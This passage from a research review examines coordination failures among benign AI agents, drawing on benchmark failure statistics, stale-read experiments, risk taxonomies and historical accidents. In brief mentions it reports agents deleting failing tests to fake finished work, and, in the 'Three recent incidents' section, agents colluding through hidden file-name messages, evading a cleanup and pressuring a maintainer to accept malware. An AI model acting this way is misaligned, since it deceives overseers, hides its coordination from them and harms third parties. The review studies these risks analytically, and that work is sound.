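| Inter-agent misalignment | 32.3% | acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), failing to ask for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
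| Task verification | 23.5% | checking incorrectly (9.1%), checking partly or not at all (8.2%), ending too early (6.2%) |

These are shares of the labelled failures, not of all runs. The frameworks failed on 41 to 86.7 per cent of benchmark tasks, depending on the framework and the benchmark. The traces come from old models, and newer ones may repeat themselves less or ask more questions.

Later taxonomies extend MAST but don't update its percentages for deployed systems. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) covers agents that work for different principals and keep their own private records. Three of MAST's failure modes, such as losing the conversation history, don't arise there because they require a shared process. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) classifies only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it can't show how often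 discussions fail. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviews 27 papers on agent failures and counts only two that focus mainly on coordination between agents.

### Are these concurrency failures?

Yang and colleagues argue that many failures which researchers attribute to poor coordination or communication are really concurrency failures. One of their main pieces of evidence is MAST's figure of 36.9 per cent for inter-agent misalignment, which they say is caused by stale reads and inconsistent state. That figure comes from a subset of 210 traces, and the share in the full dataset is 32.3 per cent.

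The explanation doesn't match MAST's categories. Acting against one's own reasoning and failing to ask for clarification account for more than three-fifths of the misalignment failures, and both can happen when no other agent changes anything. An agent that withholds information isn't reading an old value either. The closest match is probably ignoring another agent's input, at 1.9 per cent, which might happen because an agent read its messages too early. Lyu and colleagues make a similar assumption when they say that MAST's misalignment category includes agents acting on the same resource unaware of each other, but none of the category's six modes describes that.

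MAST's annotators weren't looking for stale reads, so they could have missed some. To check, Khan ran a stale-read detector on the 600 publicly released traces that the software could convert into reads and writes. The detector had been proved correct against a formal definition of a stale read. It found none, which puts the rate in traces of this kind below about 0.6 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. This result doesn't cover another 642 released traces that the software couldn't convert, including nearly all of those from the AG2 framework.

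The zero reflects the design of the frameworks more than how well agents handle concurrency. Most of the systems in MAST have agents take turns in a conversation, and few of the converted traces contained an agent reading and then writing something that another agent could change. Khan also ran 100 sessions with each of six kinds of team modelled on published examples. The five kinds that didn't share changeable data had no stale reads. The sixth, in which a planner, an executor and a monitor shared a workspace, had them in 90 of its 100 sessions. Not all of these stale reads mattered; in one, the planner had only reworded a task from planning and executing a piece of work to continuing to execute it.

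In another test, Khan found that six of sixteen common ways of organising a team allow one agent to read something while another writes it. When the agents ran at the same time, all six produced stale reads in 20 out of 20 runs, and the designs that ruled them out produced none. The results were identical with three models. Whether stale reads can occur therefore depends mainly on the team's design, and MAST can't show how common they are in designs it barely covers.

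Yang and colleagues limit their claim to agents that share changeable state, and acknowledge that reasoning or planning may be the main problem elsewhere. The experiments in earlier sections support this limited claim, but the MAST figure doesn't.

### Silo-Bench

Yang and colleagues also rely on a newer benchmark, *Silo-Bench* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which divides the data for 30 computing problems among 2 to 100 agents. The agents must exchange information until every one of them has the right answer. *Silo-Bench* reports 1,620 experiments with three open models. The best, DeepSeek-V3.1, succeeded about 37 per cent of the time on average, and its success rate fell from 61 per cent with two agents to 18 per cent with 100.

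A single agent that received all the data did better. Using GPT-OSS-120B on the hardest problems, a single agent solved 80 per cent at the smallest size, while two agents solved 41 per cent. At the size meant for 50 agents, the single agent solved 27 per cent and the team solved none. This comparison changes two things at once, the number of agents and the information each starts with. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026) warn in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* that most comparisons of agent teams have this weakness.

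Liu and colleagues classified the failures in a set of about 300 runs:

| Failure | Share of runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Premature submission | 37.2% | an agent answered before hearing from enough others |
| Consensus failure | 29.9% | agents submitted different answers |
| Computation error | 28.6% | an agent had all the data and calculated incorrectly |

Yang and colleagues add the first two percentages and attribute 67.1 per cent of failures to missing barriers (points at which every agent must wait) and conflicting states. This sum is wrong because the percentages are shares of all the classified runs, about half of which succeeded, and because it counts the 67 runs with both problems twice. Counting each run once gives 135 runs with at least one of the problems. If all 135 failed, they would account for about 91 per cent of the failures, which is more than the 67.1 per cent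 reported.

But these problems aren't clearly concurrency failures. The data never changed during a run, so no agent could hold an outdated copy of it. The agents also worked in rounds, with messages from one round arriving at the start of the next. In one run, an agent answered after contacting only 28 of 100 agents, and it could have made the same mistake if the agents had taken turns. Liu and colleagues blame the agents' reasoning, especially their failure to recognise when they had enough information and to combine it correctly. The two papers explain the failures differently even though they share three authors.

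A software barrier could still help by rejecting each agent's answer until that agent had heard from all the others. This would prevent premature submissions whatever their cause, so its success wouldn't prove that the original problem was a race between agents.

### Better models, databases and eventual consistency

Yang and colleagues reply to three groups who doubt that agents need new methods of concurrency control. One group expects better models to solve the problem. Yang and colleagues answer that conflicts become almost certain as the number of agents grows, however good the model. They also argue that negotiation is resource-intensive, that nobody can audit coordination skills hidden in a model's weights, and that no training data exists for those skills.

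The first argument holds if more agents share the same number of items, but not if their work stays separate. The last argument is weak because developers can generate training data by having agents work together, as Yang and colleagues themselves recommend. A stronger argument is that no model can respond to a change it has no way to observe.

Yang and colleagues argue against simply using existing database methods, because agents are unpredictable and repeating their reasoning takes far more resources than repeating a database operation. Khan's measurements suggest that the extra token use is often manageable. In 155 paired sessions with GPT-4o mini, the percentage increase in tokens under optimistic control was about 1.08 times the percentage of attempts that the system rejected, so a 10 per cent rejection rate meant about 11 per cent more tokens. Each rejection in this test wasted only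 one short response, though, and an agent that has to repeat an hour of work would lose much more.

Their most convincing reply, to supporters of eventual consistency, is that copies can agree with each other and still break a rule, as the merged server records did.

### Frequency in deployed systems

Benchmarks give precise failure rates, but these depend largely on the choice of tasks. Agents failed often in the CoAgent and CooperBench experiments, where the researchers chose tasks that would collide or overlap, but hardly ever interfered with each other when Xia and colleagues used past Django changes. None of these results is an estimate of how often agents fail in ordinary use.

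Papers sometimes cite benchmark failure rates as if they were production rates. For example, Nechepurenko and Shuvalov write that multi-agent systems "fail in production" at rates between 41 and 87 per cent, but they cite MAST, which measured those rates on benchmarks.

Incident reports show that failures occur outside benchmarks, but they rarely include the number of tasks that ran without trouble. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites a catalogue of 63 production incidents in which agents used too many tokens, got stuck in loops or retried without limit. These failures are expensive, but a single agent can cause any of them. The lost update that Khan reproduced in deer-flow is a better example because it affects an application that people use, but the reproduction doesn't show how often users lost work. The AWS outage involved no AI agents.

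Vendors' accounts are weaker evidence still, because companies choose which problems to publish and some sell products that solve them. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* also lists industry reports, some of which describe write conflicts, stale reads and competition for locks among agents that use vector databases (stores that agents search by meaning). Cursor's account of its agents waiting for locks is more specific, but it concerns one company's experiment.

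It is unknown how often these failures occur in deployed systems. The evidence suggests they are probably rare among agents that take turns or work on separate data, and common among agents that change the same data at the same time without checks. It is also unknown how many deployed systems belong to the second group. Khan looked for production traces of such failures and describes finding them as a research question in itself.

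## Are coordination failures among benign agents a distinct class of risk?

Organisations have to decide how to classify these failures even without knowing how often they happen. A company that treats them as a separate risk will test for them, pay for controls and make someone responsible. If they are just another kind of faulty software or misbehaving AI, its existing procedures should already cover them.

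A class of risk can be distinct in its cause, how people detect it, which controls work against it, who is responsible, or how much harm it does. It can be distinct in one of these ways but not in others. For example, lightning and cigarettes are different causes of fire, but firefighters put out both fires the same way. Whether coordination failures are distinct also depends on what they are compared with, because they could differ from other AI risks and still be the same as the failures of ordinary programs that share a database.

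### Neighbouring risks

Several other risks also involve AI agents leaving a shared system in a bad state.

| Risk | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | a person gives agents a harmful task | hackers use agents to break into a company |
| Single-agent misalignment | an agent does something its principal wouldn't accept | an agent deletes failing tests to make its code look finished |
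| Collusion | agents cooperate when they should act independently | pricing agents keep prices high together |
| Spread of one agent's error | other agents build on a false output | four agents search for a contact list that one of them invented |
| Coordination failure among benign agents | reasonable actions combine badly | two agents each shut down a server, and none is left running |

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) classifies failures in groups of agents by the agents' objectives and by whether people want them to cooperate. Miscoordination means that agents with the same objective fail to act compatibly. Conflict means that agents with partly different objectives reach an outcome that could have been better for one of them without being worse for another. Collusion is unwanted cooperation. The classification excludes risks that could arise in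 essentially the same way with a single agent.

Their example of miscoordination uses two versions of GPT-3.5 trained on different countries' driving rules. One had learned to pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, the other to the left. They failed to coordinate in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without the extra training. The models are old, but a more capable model could make the same mistake, because each rule works well as long as everyone follows it.

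Coordination failures among benign agents can be miscoordination or conflict. The two maintenance agents' failure was miscoordination, because everyone wanted one server to stay up. The agents that had to translate one program into three languages were in conflict from the start, and their failure stopped being benign when they began sabotaging each other.

Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as AI improves, whereas conflict and collusion may get worse. They reason that agents with the same preferences can coordinate if one announces its plan and the others follow. But the agents have to know that there is something to coordinate, which Hammond and colleagues acknowledge may not be obvious in unfamiliar situations. In the canary case, neither agent had reason to think that another task affected its own.

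*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) uses a broader category, "multi-agent risks", which includes collusion, cascading errors, information leaks and coordination failures. This category is too broad for choosing controls. For example, a channel where agents announce their plans helps them coordinate but also makes collusion easier.

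### Harm without a faulty agent

The case for a separate class has four premises:

1. Harm can occur even if no agent is faulty.
2. Tests of single agents miss it.
3. The controls belong to the shared system, not to the agents.
4. There may be no single party that owns this system.

*Agentic Microphysics* (Pierucci, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) suggests a way to test the first premise. It distinguishes risks that come from one agent and its tools from risks that come from interaction between agents. Researchers can test whether interaction matters by changing one feature of it, such as who sees what or who goes first, and checking whether the outcome changes. The canary case passes this test because the outcome changed when the agents took turns.

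Engineers have long known that a machine can fail even when each part works as specified. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, discusses the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander in *Engineering a Safer World* (2011). As the lander's legs unfolded, they probably sent a brief false signal to the sensors that detect touchdown. The software registered this as a landing and shut off the engines while the craft was still about 40 metres up. The legs had behaved as engineers expected, and the software had met its written requirements, which didn't mention the false signal. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, and that reliable parts don't guarantee it.

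The first premise is therefore well supported. It distinguishes coordination failures from misuse, misalignment and the spread of an error, which all start with someone or something going wrong.

### What tests of single agents miss

Each agent in the canary case would pass if tested alone. Developers rarely test agents together. Anderson found only two exceptions in system cards, the documents that report a new model's test results. One was a set of basic tests of what Claude Opus 5 can do in a group, and the other was Vending Bench Arena, in which agents run competing businesses.

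Testing every combination of agents is impractical. Twenty different agents need 20 individual tests, but they form 190 pairs and more than a million groups of two or more. A good score on an individual test is also a poor predictor of other results. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four agent-safety benchmarks and found no evidence that the benchmarks ranked the models alike (agreement was 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1). If a model's score on one safety test doesn't predict its score on another, it probably doesn't predict how a group of agents will behave.

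Even so, the second premise is too strong. A tester can expose many stale reads with a single agent by changing the shared state partway through its task. In the server example, a script could shut down the second server just after the agent has checked it. If the agent then shuts down the first, the test has exposed a stale read. Sieve tests Kubernetes controllers in a similar way.

Such a test covers only the disturbances someone thought to include, and it can miss harm that an agent does to others. Creating the canary looks harmless unless a repair is under way. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* therefore recommends testing the agents together, starting with a few agents and a small range of actions and gradually adding more. It recommends joint tests when the agents belong to different organisations. If that isn't possible, a company can build stand-ins for the other organisations'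 agents, but the results depend on how well it guesses their behaviour.

### What an agent can't do alone

Agents can take some precautions themselves. Suppose other writers change a record about once an hour, at random times, and an agent acts on it a minute after reading it. The chance that the record has changed in the meantime is about 1.7 per cent. If the agent rereads the record one second before acting, the chance falls to about 0.03 per cent. But only the system that holds the record can check that it hasn't changed and accept the write in a single step, which reduces the chance to zero.

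The third premise is therefore true of guarantees, though good habits in the agents also help. Pierucci and colleagues point out that designers choose the rules of interaction, including whether agents act in turn and what they can see, remember and have permission to do. Designers can change these rules without retraining a model. Pierucci and colleagues also cite research on collusion in which prompt instructions could fail, while rules enforced from outside reduced the harm.

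### Who has authority over the whole

The Gradient Institute's *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, commissioned by the Australian government, sorts deployments by the least governance that any two interacting agents have in common.

| Tier | Who sets the rules | Example of shared state | Who can stop or undo a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | one organisation | a company's own cluster | that organisation |
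| Federated governance | several organisations by agreement, or a platform they all use | an online marketplace | the platform, or the participants together |
| Open environment | nobody for the system as a whole | a public directory of tools for agents | each operator, for its own part only |

The same work uses two hypothetical cases to show what changes when agents work across organisations. In one, a buyer's agent and a supplier's agent share a record of an order for 18 units of coffee, with the delivery date 03-07-2026. The buyer's agent means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent reads it as 18 crates on 3 July. Comparing the two sides' copies would not reveal the problem, because they are identical.

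In the other, a company authorises an agent to spend up to $20,000 on servers. The company lowers the limit to $10,000 during several days of negotiation, but the agent checked the limit only at the start and closes a deal above the new one. This is an ordinary stale read, except that the company can't reverse it on its own. The seller is now a party to the purchase, so the company has to use the marketplace's dispute process.

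In an open environment, there may be no single operator that can stop a failure. Stock exchanges have automatic trading halts, and operators of software registries can withdraw a faulty release. No equivalent works across many platforms, and it isn't clear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted everyone else's business.

Responsibility can also be unclear after the event, because the harm may have come from many individually reasonable actions, with no decisive step. The Gradient Institute calls this "diffuse causation" and recommends that organisations assign responsibility beforehand, for example to the system's owner. Better logs help when part of the record is missing or the decisive step is hard to find, but not when there is no such step. Hammond and colleagues note that legal liability often depends on whether someone failed to take reasonable care. If neither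 the developer nor the user of an agent could have expected the harm, neither may be liable. If several parties are liable, the law in many countries lets an injured person claim the full amount from any one of them.

The fourth premise has less evidence than the others. The clearest measured cases, such as the canary, occurred in systems with a single owner, who could have added a check. The Gradient Institute's 2026 interviews with companies suggest that few deliberately connect agents with different business functions, although agents do interact through shared documents, calendars and code. A company may also enter the federated tier or an open environment without noticing, for instance if it builds a chatbot for human customers and they start sending their own agents to talk to it.

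### The case against a separate class

An engineer could accept all four premises and still see no new class of risk, because a system can be badly designed even when every component works. Both canary agents worked properly, but somebody let them act on the same cluster without a check for conflicts. The lander's parts also worked, but its requirements were incomplete. On this view, "coordination failure among benign agents" is a new name for a design error, and it emphasizes the agents when the problem is the system around them.

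Ordinary programs fail in the same way, as the AWS outage showed. Hammond and colleagues exclude risks that arise in the same way with a single agent. If they also excluded risks that arise in the same way without AI, they would exclude most coordination failures. Two short scripts can shut down both servers just as the maintenance agents did, and a serializable database can prevent either pair from doing so.

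The general theory is old as well. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some accidents are built into certain systems. These systems have two properties:

- Interactive complexity: parts affect each other in ways that designers didn't plan and operators can't readily see.
- Tight coupling: one event leads quickly to the next, with little slack or time to intervene.

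Perrow's main example was the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where several small failures combined in a way the operators couldn't understand in time. "Normal" means that such accidents follow from the nature of the system, not that they are common. Extra safety devices may not help, because they also add complexity.

A group of agents with wide access to a cluster is interactively complex, but how tightly they are coupled depends on the design. A merge queue or a waiting period before a deletion takes effect gives people time to intervene. Leveson is less pessimistic than Perrow and treats safety as a control problem, in which engineers should work out which conditions must always hold and make sure that something enforces them. She also warns about cases like that of the maintenance agents, where two controllers act on the same process and neither knows what the other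 is doing.

These objections refute any claim that AI agents have introduced a new kind of accident, but they don't settle whether the established remedies still work when agents write to the shared state.

### What agents change

AI agents resemble ordinary programs in some respects and human employees in others.

| | Ordinary program | Employee | AI agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it reads | set by its code | varies | varies |
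| What it can change | usually a few things | whatever the job requires | often everything its user can |
| Usual time between reading and writing | milliseconds | minutes or longer | seconds to minutes |
| Do several make the same choice? | yes, given the same input | sometimes | often |
| Can it improvise? | no | yes | yes |

An agent decides what to read as it goes. This is probably the most important difference, because many methods for finding conflicts in advance, such as the one Fekete and colleagues used, require knowing what will be read.

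Agents with broad permissions can affect each other in more ways. The remedy is to give each agent only the access its role requires, as human organisations do with their staff. This is harder with a general-purpose agent, whose next task may need different access.

Agents are slow enough for data to change while they reason, but fast compared with people. Hammond and colleagues imagine an assistant that reserves a table at every restaurant in town within minutes so that its user can choose later. Restaurants can take free bookings partly because few people would bother to make so many.

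**Correlated choices.** The Gradient Institute argues that one flaw copied across many agents has no parallel in a workforce of people who think independently. Ordinary software is even more uniform, but an engineer can read the code to see what a program will choose. People may not know what a thousand copies of an agent will choose until the agents act.

Leveson's method of analysis starts from the actions that each controller can take, but an agent with access to the command line can improvise and has no fixed list of actions. Restricting the agent to registered tools provides a list but makes the agent less flexible. Improvisation sometimes helps, as when the canary agent in CoAgent's test corrected its own mistake.

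Agents can be as unpredictable as people and as easy to copy as programs, and this combination matters more than any single property. Methods for checking programs rely on engineers knowing the code, while methods for managing employees rely on people working at a human pace and caring about keeping their jobs. Neither set of methods fits agents completely, which makes known failures more likely and harder to rule out in advance, but they still happen in the same way.

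### The Flash Crash

*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines risk by the probability of a harmful event and the extent of its impact. The paper calls a risk systemic if it could affect a large part of society, even if it is unlikely. Nobody has measured how likely coordination failures are, but there are precedents for the extent of their impact.

On 6 May 2010, the US stock market lost about $1 trillion in 15 minutes, then recovered most of it almost as quickly. In a joint report that year, the market regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, wrote that a large investor had started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts (agreements whose value follows share prices). The program was set to sell at a rate of 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

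High-frequency trading programs bought many of these contracts and rapidly resold them to one another. This raised the volume without bringing in many new buyers, and the selling program sold faster in response. For example, if volume rises from 10,000 contracts a minute to 80,000, a 9 per cent target rises from 900 contracts a minute to 7,200. The fall in futures prices spread to shares. Then the futures exchange's automatic safeguard, which didn't depend on identifying the program responsible, paused trading for five seconds, and prices began to recover.

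The crash is an imperfect precedent. Hammond and colleagues note that later studies found the high-frequency programs had contributed to the crash but hadn't caused it. The programs were also competing, so by Hammond and colleagues' definitions the crash was conflict, not miscoordination. Not everyone involved was benign, since US prosecutors later charged a trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing fake orders that day. The crash shows that programs following simple rules can greatly amplify a shock, but not that they would have started one on their own.

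Coordination failures can also kill people. In 2002, two aircraft were on a collision course over Überlingen, Germany. An automatic system told the first crew to climb and the second to descend, but an air traffic controller told the first crew to descend. The first crew obeyed the controller and the second obeyed the system, so both aircraft descended and collided, and 71 people died. Either set of instructions would probably have kept the aircraft apart if both crews had followed it. The controller had noticed the danger late, so there was some error, but each crew was following an instruction meant to prevent a collision.

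### Three recent incidents with AI agents

Anderson, a research strategist at the Cooperative AI Foundation, reviews three recent incidents that involved several AI agents:

- OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity test. They secretly exchanged information by using file names in a compromised system as a message board, and some justified continuing because others were doing the same.
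- During tests by the UK AI Security Institute, copies of Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed the maintainer of an open source project to accept malware. They also used public code repositories to coordinate with copies in other test runs.
- A hacking group called GTG-1002 split an espionage campaign into harmless-looking tasks and gave them to separate Claude agents.

The hacking campaign was misuse, and in the other two cases the agents coordinated when they should have worked independently, so none of the three was a coordination failure among benign agents. They provide no evidence of how harmful miscoordination can be, though people may cite them as evidence for "multi-agent risk" in general.

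It helps to distinguish miscoordination from collusion. OpenAI believes that training agents to work under an orchestrator was an important reason they deferred to other agents during the attack. Such training may reduce miscoordination while making collusion more likely. A developer that measured only a combined rate of multi-agent failures could miss that change.

The incidents also suggest that failures differ in how they respond to countermeasures. OpenAI cleared the agents' first message board without realising what it was, and the agents later set up another. Benign agents have no reason to get around a version check, so a control that works against them should keep working. But a benign failure may go unnoticed for a long time, since every agent reports success.

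The amount of harm depends mainly on what the agents control. If two agents mistakenly shut down a website's servers, the site goes offline, but the same mistake with cooling pumps could be fatal.

### Where the difference lies

The evidence supports some meanings of "distinct" and not others.

| Meaning | Distinct from other AI risks? | Distinct from failures of ordinary programs? |
|---|---|---|
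| Cause | yes, because no agent has to be faulty | no |
| Detection | mostly, because tests need several agents or surroundings that change | partly, because nobody can list an agent's reads and actions in advance |
| Controls | yes, and some of them make collusion easier | mostly no, though software has to enforce more of them |
| Responsibility | sometimes, when no step was decisive or several parties share the system | partly, because courts have little basis for deciding what an agent's user should have expected |
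| Severity | no evidence | no evidence |

Coordination failures among benign agents are therefore best understood as a familiar kind of system accident that AI makes harder to predict. They deserve their own entry in an organisation's list of AI risks, because measures against misuse and misalignment won't prevent them. The people who run the shared databases, clusters and repositories are best placed to deal with these failures, but may have no part in deciding whether a model is safe to use.
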